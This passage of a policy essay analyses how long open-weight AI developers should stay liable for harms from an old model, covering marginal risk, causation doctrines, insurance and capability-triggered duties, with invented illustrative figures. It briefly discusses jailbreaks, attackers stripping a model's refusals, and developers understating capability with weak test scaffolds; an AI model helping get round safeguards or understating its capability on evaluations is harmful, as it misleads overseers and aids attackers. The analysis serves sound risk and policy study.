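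The people who run likely targets are a better audience for a warning. The developer cannot identify every hospital with a weak network, but it can warn national cybersecurity agencies, software makers and industry groups, which can pass the warning on. It is unclear whether section 10 extends this far. *Patton* concerned buyers, and hospitals that never used M are bystanders. But section 10 refers to "those to whom a warning might be provided", which could include bystanders.

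A useful warning should identify the weaknesses the modified M exploits, so that defenders can fix them. Because the same details would help attackers, the developer should follow Drupal's practice and first tell the people who can make the fixes. Similarly, Z.AI gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to Tse and colleagues.

A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably fail to prevent harm A, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the warning reaches 60 percent of the organisations at risk, half of those act on it, and their action has a 50 percent chance of stopping this kind of attack. The chance of protecting any one victim is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of an attack costing $10 million, the expected saving is 0.15 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $375,000,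 which is more than the cost of a $200,000 warning. The real saving would be smaller if an attacker who met a patched network moved on to another.

The same arithmetic makes the duty hard to enforce through lawsuits. A victim who sues over a missing warning must usually show that the warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and 15 percent is far short of that. In *Lovick*, Wil-Rich argued that nobody had proved a warning would have prevented the accident. A regulator, however, can fine a developer for staying silent whether or not a warning would have saved a particular victim. A duty to warn about old weights therefore works better as a regulatory duty than as a ground for compensation.

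By March 2038, when harm B occurs, M is more than eleven years old. The Kansas court quoted with approval a Wisconsin decision that it would be unreasonable to make manufacturers warn every year about household goods that are 6 to 35 years old and long outdated. But the Wisconsin judges were worried about the cost of tracing every owner. M's developer can keep its 2030 notice on the download page, and update it when a re-test gives a worse result, without tracing anyone. It could reasonably owe that much for as long as it offers the file.

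## Whether an old model still adds to the risk

Suppose that in 2030, when M reaches 55 percent, other free models score 80 percent (another invented figure) on the same test after a similar amount of work. M's developer can then also argue that publishing M made no difference, because anyone who wanted to break into a network in 2031 could have used a better model.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, which is the total risk.

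If attackers always use the best free tool, M adds to the risk only to the extent that it beats the next best one. That lead can shrink even as M improves, if the other tool improves faster.

| Year (all scores invented) | M at its best (%) | Best other free model (%) | Points M adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2030 | 55 | 80 | 0 |

M scores more than four times as high in 2030 as in 2027, and adds nothing.

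The comparison is fair only if testers work equally hard on both models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for misuse with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which it had not fine-tuned. This probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss would add, which is the safer mistake before a release. Testers can easily make the opposite mistake with an old model. If they compare the original M with rivals running in the best scaffolds of 2031, M will look more obsolete than it is.

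The answer also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, for instance one with only 2023-level technology, with a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. In 2030, M adds a lot of risk relative to the first baseline and none relative to the second. Developers have not agreed on which to use, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against a stable baseline.

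*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found too little research to say how much open models add to risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Casper and colleagues still consider the size of this added risk unclear.

### How quickly newer models overtake old ones

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

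Those models were closed, which makes them imperfect substitutes for M because their owners can refuse requests and shut accounts. M becomes replaceable when a better model is free to download, which usually happens soon afterwards. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. For hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

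In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the first closed leader of each period. Open reasoning models took 8.5 months. Open agents took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the time as halving each period, which fits the 4.8 months better than the 6. Epoch AI's figure for the overall gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

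How quickly one open-weight model overtakes another is more relevant to M. In Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.6. Qwen3-235B, published eleven days earlier, scores 145.0, although the margins of error overlap. GLM-5.2, published ten months after gpt-oss-120b, scores 152.7, and its margin of error does not overlap with that of gpt-oss-120b. This 12-point difference is larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

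A higher-scoring model does not always replace a lower-scoring one. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. These scores also describe models soon after release, before other people could spend years fine-tuning them.

### How long people keep using old models

Some old models stay in use long after better ones appear. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find computers running Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on a user's own machine. They could see only computers whose owners had left them open to the public, about 16,000 on the last day. The model names llama3 and mistral appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data, while the median model name appeared on 18.

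Other measures of use can make an old model seem more retired than it is. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. A model that peaked at a million users and now has 400,000 would be past its lifespan. That definition is reasonable for studying which models scientists use, but it doesn't show that an old model has stopped adding to the risk, because one user is enough to cause harm B.

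*The ATOM Report* (2026) relies mainly on downloads and counts more than 3 billion for about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. Someone who downloaded M in 2027 could still run it in 2038 without adding to any later download count.

None of these figures measures misuse. Xu and colleagues recorded which models people had installed, not how they used them, and would have missed careful attackers, who would not leave a machine open to the public. Criminals may also choose models differently from other users. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. People who want such a tool probably care more about being able to alter it and run it unobserved than about having the newest model.

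### A rule with a moving baseline

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Assessors first score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it then, when supposedly no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to find it today scores zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability.

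As Riegler and colleagues describe the scale, a zero requires a public tool that gives an equivalent result on a reasonable timescale, in an equivalent harness and without additional expert input. A free model that reaches 80 percent only when specialists run it would not meet these conditions if a beginner could get 55 percent from the stranger's version of M. Anthropic designed the scale to rank jailbreaks, but a law could use a similar baseline to decide when a developer's duty ends.

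### The argument that responsibility should lapse

The argument for ending a developer's responsibility is that its duties are meant to prevent harm, and they prevent little once a better free model exists. Even deleting every copy of the old model would then leave most attackers as capable as before. The duties would still take money and skilled people's time, and the people re-testing the old model could do more good by testing the one that replaced it.

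Some developers already reason this way about new models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Under this reasoning, a company might relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Tse and colleagues are more moderate, recommending lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation, for open-weight releases well below the frontier.

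The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, and that many others besides developers can prevent harm, including cybersecurity firms and fertilizer sellers. Those others can still prevent harm, but the claim about negligible advantages is outdated, at least for hacking. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos Preview complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

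For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before a better model removes M's marginal risk. Attackers must know about the better model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The third condition often fails, because an attacker could plan with a strong hosted model and use M for the steps the hosted model refuses.

The first two conditions lend themselves to a rough calculation. Suppose 100 attackers use M in 2031, and treat the test scores as chances of success. About 55 of them succeed. If M did not exist, a share s of them would switch to the better model and the rest would give up, so 80 × s would succeed. M adds to the harm only if

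80 × s < 55,

which means that fewer than about 69 percent would have switched. If 90 percent would have switched, 72 attacks would have succeeded without M. M's existence would then have prevented 17 successful attacks by keeping people on a worse tool.

So the developer's argument depends on what M's users would have done without M, which usage data cannot show. The existence of a better model is not enough to support the argument.

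### Objections to the argument

A rule that excuses each developer whose model adds nothing to what the others provide can leave nobody responsible for the risk the models create together. Suppose two free models score 80 percent, M scores 55, and the next best tool scores 20. Removing any one of the three models would still leave attackers with a tool that scores 80 percent, so each developer could truthfully say that its model adds nothing. But removing all three would lower the best score available to attackers by 60 points, to 20 percent.

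The rule would also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The baseline consists largely of earlier releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores only five points more than the last, together they add fifty points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". A fixed historical baseline would prevent it, but the Forum points out that careful developers could then fall behind less careful ones. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend means the threshold for release should change.

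M is part of that history. Another developer may have justified its own release in 2028 by pointing out that M was already freely available. M's developer could even make M replaceable by publishing a more dangerous successor. It would then be responsible for the successor, but it would be odd if that release also ended its responsibility for M.

Some attackers may also prefer M to a stronger model. M may run on a cheaper computer, and the stranger's version may come with instructions that people have followed for years. The cost advantage may not last, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. Safeguards in later models could give attackers a longer-lasting reason to prefer M. If later developers remove hacking material from their training data, their models may be better at most things but harder to turn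 into hacking tools, which would make M more attractive to attackers as it ages.

The release of better models can strengthen the case that M adds to accident risk. If newer models give safer medical advice, someone who follows bad advice from M in 2031 is worse off than if they had used one. Williams and colleagues add that accident risks grow with the number of people exposed, so another developer's faulty model does not make M's faults harmless.

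These objections apply to different kinds of responsibility. Replaceability is a good reason to spend less on preventing misuse of M, provided that someone is monitoring the models that replaced it. It is a much weaker reason to refuse compensation to someone M has already hurt, because a better model in 2030 does not change whether the developer was careless in January 2027.

### When several causes would each have been enough

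M's developer could argue that M did not cause harm A, because without M the attacker would have used another model to cause it.

US courts have long made an exception to the usual test of causation when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. In the textbook case, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The usual test would excuse both people if applied strictly, so courts treat both fires as causes. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adopts this rule.

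In a harder example from Williams and colleagues, someone works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold each company liable.

In both examples, every cause reached the victim. The better model of 2031 did not, because the attacker used M, so it is more like a fire that somebody could have started but didn't. Courts generally do not excuse a person who caused harm just because someone else might have caused it later. The victim of harm A therefore may not need the exception, though it would help if the attacker had used M and another model together and either alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

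The damages might still be reduced if the attacker could have used another model. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power line and died of electric shock. New Hampshire's highest court held that if the fall would probably have killed him anyway, the power company owed nothing for his death, though it might owe something for any suffering from the shock. But the boy was already falling when he grabbed the line, so to rely on this case, M's developer would need evidence that the attacker was about to attack the same victim with another model.

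The developer has a better argument if the victim complains that the developer should never have published M. The court would then have to consider what would have happened if M had never been available, and the attacker might well have learned to use something else. No court seems to have decided this question for published weights.

### Market-share liability

A different problem arises when the victim cannot tell which product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her tumours on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not find out which of the many companies that sold DES had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

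New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It refused to excuse a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy, even if the company could prove it had not made the plaintiff's pills. Courts in Illinois and Iowa rejected market-share liability for DES. Most courts have declined to extend it to other products, though Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a related approach for lead pigment in 2005.

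Suppose investigators of harm B can establish only that the attacker used one of three old models, which account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of downloads. For a $10 million loss, the developers would owe $5 million, $3 million and $2 million respectively. All of these figures are invented.

Dividing liability by market share would be hard to justify for AI models. DES pills had essentially the same formula whoever made them, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable measure of the danger it had created. Open-weight models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Only copies of the same model are interchangeable, and those all come from one developer. Downloads measure a model's popularity rather than its danger, so a developer that had carefully removed hacking material from its training data could owe the most simply because honest users liked its model.

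Market-share liability also does not overcome the replaceability defence. It helps victims who do not know whose product harmed them, but M's developer may admit that the attacker used M and argue that using M made no difference.

### Attackers' tools and defenders' tools

M's danger also depends on how well its targets can defend themselves. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method for assessing marginal risk, in which one step covers existing defences.

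*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between an attacker and a defender as a game played in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a software flaw and build an exploit, a working way to attack through it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each side's AI model determines that side's chance of completing a step in a given week.

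The defender's protection depended on the gap between its model and the attacker's. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and the defender's losses hardly changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the older Claude Opus 4.6, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender lost much less.

The paper's weekly success rates also give a rough idea of what happens when the attacker's model is much older. The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success, and the average total time is the sum of these waits. A defender with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to release a patch.

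| Attacker's model | Average weeks to build an exploit |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 39 |

An attacker using Mythos Preview usually finishes before the patch is released. Everyone has installed the patch by about week 19, and an attacker using GPT-4o finishes long after that. Studying the released patch to locate the flaw is faster, but with GPT-4o it still takes until about week 27.

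These figures are only illustrative. Landolt and colleagues took the success rates from a panel of AI-simulated experts, not from measurements, and modelled at most three flaws at a time. An old model in a new scaffold would also do better than its original success rates suggest, so M would be less far behind in 2038 than its age implies.

Real defenders are often slower too. Xu and colleagues looked at five known security flaws in Ollama and found that at most 2.9 percent of the exposed machines running a vulnerable version upgraded in place. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

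By March 2038, M may pose little risk to a hospital that installs updates promptly and checks its network with current AI models. But a hospital still running software from 2027 could be as exposed to M as it was in 2031, even if most attackers have switched to better tools.

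## How the length of liability affects the decision to release

A court that makes M's developer pay for harm B in 2038 cannot change how the developer chose the training data, tested the model or decided to publish it before January 2027. Zhang argues that what a developer does before a release matters more because nobody can undo the release. Liability for distant harm therefore prevents harm mainly by influencing the developer's decisions before release, and the strength of that influence depends on how much the developer expects distant lawsuits to cost.

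### The expected cost on release day

Consider one year, t years after release. If the chance of harm in that year is pₜ and the damages would be D, the average bill is pₜ × D. The developer pays only if it still exists. If its chance of surviving any given year is s, its chance of surviving t years is sᵗ. A bill due later is also cheaper today, because a company that earns a return of r a year can set aside 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ dollars now for each dollar it will owe in year t. Adding up the years until liability ends in year T gives the expected cost:

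E = Σ pₜ × D × sᵗ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to T.

Suppose a catastrophe caused with M would bring damages of $1 billion. The chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year in years 1 to 5 and 0.5 percent a year in years 6 to 15, because people get more out of M over time. The developer has a 95 percent chance of staying in business each year and uses a discount rate of 8 percent. All figures in this example are invented.

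| Years after release | Expected harm | Expected cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| 6 to 10 | $25 million | $9.1 million |
| 11 to 15 | $25 million | $4.8 million |
| Total | $55 million | $17.4 million |

A ten-year end date removes only about 28 percent of the developer's expected cost, although about 45 percent of the expected harm comes after year ten. The cost falls by less because a dollar of damages in year 11 counts for only 24 cents on the day of release, and a dollar in year 15 for 15 cents. The end date therefore leaves people harmed after year ten with no compensation, but removes only about a quarter of the developer's financial reason to be careful.

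Part of this reduction is reasonable, since anyone would rather pay later than sooner. But the harm is just as bad for the victim if the developer has gone out of business. With the 8 percent discount alone, the expected harm would be worth $26.8 million today. The developer leaves out another $9.5 million only because it may no longer exist to pay.

An end date on liability removes much less of the developer's expected cost if harm comes early than if the model becomes dangerous slowly. Suppose the yearly chance of harm is 0.5 percent in years 1 to 10 and 0.1 percent in years 11 to 15, perhaps because newer models soon replace M. The total expected harm is still $55 million, but the developer's expected cost rises to $27.4 million, and a ten-year end date removes only 3.5 percent of it. A five-year end date, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would remove about 37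 percent of the cost in this case and about 80 percent if the harm came late.

The calculation also assumes that every harm leads to a successful lawsuit. If victims identified M, sued and won in only one case in five, every cost above would be a fifth as large. The percentages would stay the same, but $3.5 million is probably too little to affect a large company's plans.

### More care or no release

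A developer facing a higher expected cost can make the model safer or decide not to release it. Suppose an $8 million precaution, such as filtering the training data more thoroughly, would halve the chance of harm each year. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents harm with a present value of about $13.4 million. The developer's choice depends on how long it is liable and how much the release is worth to it.

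| Length of liability | Release worth $18 million to the developer | Release worth $15 million to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | Takes the precaution and publishes | Does not publish |
| 10 years | Publishes without the precaution | Publishes without the precaution |

With 15 years of liability, the precaution saves the developer $8.7 million, which is more than it costs. With 10 years, it saves only $6.3 million, so the developer skips it. The longer period therefore makes the more valuable release safer and prevents the less valuable one.

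Preventing a release can be a loss if other people would have benefited from the model. An open-weight developer keeps only a small part of its model's value, because most of the benefit goes to people who use it for free. It may therefore withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. However, the developer also ignores some of the harm. Nobody knows whether the benefit it doesn't keep is larger than the harm it ignores, and the answer probably varies from model to model.

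### Developers that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to fully compensate its victims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a paper on AI legal services, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that such companies disregard any liability beyond their assets. A company that owns $50 million has no more to lose from a $1 billion judgment than from a $50 million one. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of liability for environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect.

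The next table applies the same late-harm figures to three developers.

| Developer (all figures invented) | Chance of surviving each year | Assets | Expected cost, 15 years | Expected cost, 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company in the example | 95% | At least $1 billion | $17.4 million | $12.6 million |
| A larger, more stable company | 99% | At least $1 billion | $24.6 million | $16.4 million |
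| A start-up | 80% | $50 million | $0.26 million | $0.23 million |

Five more years of liability cost the stable company $8.1 million and the start-up about $28,000. Longer liability therefore most influences companies that would probably still exist to pay, and hardly influences a start-up that publishes an equally dangerous model. It also gives a large company a reason to publish through a subsidiary that owns very little.

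The start-up's founders may worry more than the table suggests. They could lose the whole company, and they would have to pay lawyers even if they won in court. But these worries are mostly about the next few years, not year 12.

M's developer may have dissolved by March 2038, in which case the victim of harm B would have a valid claim but nobody to pay it. Extending liability from ten years to fifteen would not help this victim.

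Liability may be harder to enforce against foreign developers. Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and a US court may struggle to collect damages from a company with no US assets. The European Union's directive lets victims sue an importer or authorised representative instead, but a model that people download for free from a foreign site may have neither.

Victims will then look for someone they can sue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent from the Chinese start-up Monica AI that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company using the agent injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest party to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm. Long liability could similarly fall mainly on American and European developers. If they stopped publishing while foreign competitors continued,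 attackers would lose little because they could use the competitors' models.

Withholding a model might hurt defenders more than attackers, particularly if the defenders cannot use foreign models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to release open weights with separate factors for attackers' access to substitutes and defenders' access to the model. That seems right, because withholding can delay the two groups by very different amounts.

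Universities and volunteers usually earn nothing from a release, so even a small expected cost can outweigh any financial reason to publish. The EU directive mostly exempts them because they supply software non-commercially. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes an exemption based on the licence instead, in a Californian law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. After open-source groups objected that small volunteer projects could not comply, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it.

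That exemption would be a poor model for liability, because a test based on the licence would protect a trillion-dollar company that publishes open weights as much as it protects a student. The EU's test of commercial activity fits the reason for the exemption much better, although its boundaries are unclear.

### Insurance

Insurance could partly solve the problem of developers that cannot pay damages. An insurer that expects to pay for harm in 2035 will charge for it in the premium, so the developer pays some of the cost even if it could never pay the damages itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

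But insurers have started to exclude AI. For years, ordinary business policies covered AI losses by default because they did not mention AI, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives summaries from Verisk, the office's parent company:

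| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

CG 35 08 is especially relevant to developers because they would look to product liability insurance for protection against a claim that their model was defective. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance.

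It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from admitted (state-licensed) insurers. The 2,369 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many policies each record represents.

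Insurers are understandably cautious. Lyons explains that an AI fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and there is little history of losses to base prices on. EconoFact, an economics website, also cites a lack of reliable data on incidents. Publishing the weights makes both problems worse, because every copy of M has the same flaws and M's abilities may grow.

Even the largest developers have trouble buying enough cover. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the $1 billion in the example. The head of cyber risk at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers broadly lacked the capacity to cover model providers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money instead.

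Long liability is also hard to insure, because business liability policies usually last a year. M's developer could be fully insured in 2027 and find in 2031, after M has crossed the concern line, that no insurer will renew without an AI exclusion. A law requiring insurance would have to deal with this, for instance by making the developer pay, before release, for coverage of the whole liability period. Few insurers seem likely to sell a ten-year policy at present, so the requirement could amount to a ban on open releases.

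### Evidence from aircraft and medical devices

In 1994, Congress set an 18-year limit on small-aircraft makers' liability, which is the closest thing to an experiment on an end date for liability. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that US manufacturers' shipments roughly tripled, from 928 aircraft in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000. A representative of one large manufacturer said its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. An industry association reported that investment in research and development had risen by more than 150 percent.

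These figures support the case for an end date less strongly than they appear to. Shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level, and the average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. The six experts GAO consulted, three of them from aviation associations, rated the law as the largest contributor to the recovery in manufacturing, but they also credited a strong economy and new schemes for sharing business aircraft.

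The aircraft industry also had far more old products than AI developers have. Before 1994, manufacturers could face claims over any aircraft they had made, and some planes from the 1930s were still flying. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, estimate that manufacturers stopped being liable for 65 percent of the small aircraft in use as soon as the 1994 law took effect. A similar law would give much less immediate relief to an AI developer that had been releasing models for only a few years.

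Helland and Tabarrok tested whether ending liability made flying more dangerous. They compared accidents among aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after 1994, allowing for differences in age, model and year of manufacture. Once manufacturers were no longer liable, the chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent. A separate comparison, using only models that reached the age limit after 1994, gave nearly the same result. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives a figure of about 13.6 percent from the study's published version.

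The likely explanation is that pilots and owners became more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They flew less at night and retired some aircraft sooner. The manufacturers could not have changed their precautions, because they had built the planes at least 18 years earlier.

That makes the study a close parallel to old weights, and it suggests that ending liability for M in 2037 might make companies that use M more careful. But an attacker has no reason to become more careful, and the hospital they break into may never have chosen to use M. The study also cannot show whether manufacturers design new aircraft less carefully when they know in advance that their liability will end. For open weights, that effect matters more, because the developer takes nearly all its precautions before release.

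Medical implants provide better evidence about whether liability makes suppliers withdraw. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how large suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers. Patents for implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices, even excluding the two types of implant most affected by lawsuits. Patents for the suppliers' own materials did not fall noticeably.

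In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the medical implants, and implant patents recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo think suppliers could similarly withdraw from AI, where a few large suppliers serve many small companies that might go bankrupt when sued.

DuPont earned little from implants but could afford to pay damages over them, and a large AI company may be in the same position with a free model. The effect on open weights could be even larger, because DuPont could stop supplying implant makers and keep selling to everyone else, while a developer who publishes weights cannot keep them from the people likely to cause harm.

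Other research is less worrying. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies that found, on average, more research spending or patenting where liability was higher, possibly because companies had more reason to develop safer products. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending major lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon afterwards, and the devices that followed were safer. Applications for other types of device did not decline.

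Liability can therefore greatly reduce innovation in some circumstances and improve safety in others. It seems to harm innovation most when it falls on a supplier that earns little from the risky use and cannot predict the claims, as is the case for many open-weight developers. But none of these studies compares, say, five years of liability with fifteen, so they are better evidence about who should be liable than about for how long.

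### Who would lose from long liability

If long liability led to fewer open releases, it would mostly harm people other than the developers. AI Frontiers counted 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models by August 2025. Small companies often build on free models because they cannot afford to train their own. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) argues that having fewer open models would disproportionately harm these companies, and that a market with only closed models would concentrate economic and cultural power in a few companies.

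Researchers would also lose access to the weights, which let outsiders look for hidden faults and let businesses process private data on their own machines without sending it to a model's developer. A hospital could lose a tool for checking its own network.

AI Frontiers adds that open developers face more uncertainty than closed ones under the same rule, because they no longer control their models after release and have no agreed standard of reasonable care. A company can plan for an expected cost of $17 million, but may refuse to release a model if its lawyers cannot tell whether the cost will be nothing or $1 billion.

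Long liability need not apply to most releases. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others, and that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. A rule that covered only the most capable models would exempt nearly all of these, including most of those published by students and small companies. It would also apply mainly to developers with enough money for liability to influence them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting access to open models but supports making commercial distributors liable for inadequate safeguards, because this would give them a reason to invest in safety.

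A rule that covers only a few models could still affect many others, since many of the smaller models are modified versions of a few large ones. If Alibaba stopped publishing its most capable Qwen models because of liability, nobody could make derivatives of them. Developers might also keep their models just below the legal threshold, though that would not be a bad outcome if the threshold measured danger well.

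M is harder for a narrow rule to cover. It is too small to meet the thresholds in SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, and it scored far below the concern line on release day. A rule based on size or test score at release would therefore exclude M, even though it later caused both harms. To include M, the rule would have to cover models that become dangerous after release, and a developer could not be sure at release whether its model would be one of them.

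## Obligations that follow capability rather than the calendar

A rule could cover M without anyone having to predict its future if it gave the developer capability-indexed obligations, which are duties that depend on what people can do with M at the time. Such an obligation might start when M passes 50 percent on the hacking test and stop when M no longer adds to the danger. A fixed-term obligation stops on a set date, whatever M can do by then.

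Anyone writing a capability-indexed rule has to choose:

1. what to measure;
2. who measures it;
3. what triggers a duty;
4. what ends the duty.

These choices depend on one another. For example, if developers test their own models, the trigger has to be clear enough for someone else to check.

### Choosing a measure

Four plausible measures give very different accounts of M's first three years. All the figures in the table are invented.

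| Measure | January 2027 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Score on the dangerous-capability test | 12% | 55% |
| Compute-equivalent gain from enhancements | 1 | 20 |
| Gap to the best other free model | 4 points ahead | 25 points behind |

M has not changed when measured by training compute. Its test score and compute-equivalent gain suggest that it has become far more dangerous, but the gap to other free models suggests that it hardly matters any more.

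Training compute is the easiest measure to check, because the developer knows it before release and it never changes. Because it never changes, it cannot trigger a duty when someone builds a better scaffold. A rule can still use it to decide which models to cover at the start. But in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the EU's AI Act, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon stop fitting its purpose. A developer could also stay under a threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers, if the rule didn't count the compute used for the large model.

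A test score is the most direct measure of the danger, but it depends heavily on how the test is run. If M has a 20 percent chance of success on every task, and the test allows four independent attempts and counts any success, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. A change in the test's rules could therefore take M over the concern line, so the rule has to limit how much computing a tester may use on each task. A limit in dollars seems better than a limit in attempts, because as computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more attempts for testers and attackers alike.

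Developers could game the test to make M look less capable than it is, by using a poor scaffold or by leaving in place refusals that any attacker would remove. The test could also overstate M's capabilities, because a scaffold or a fine-tuned version can contain the answers to a test written in 2030 even though M's original weights cannot. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tasks secret.

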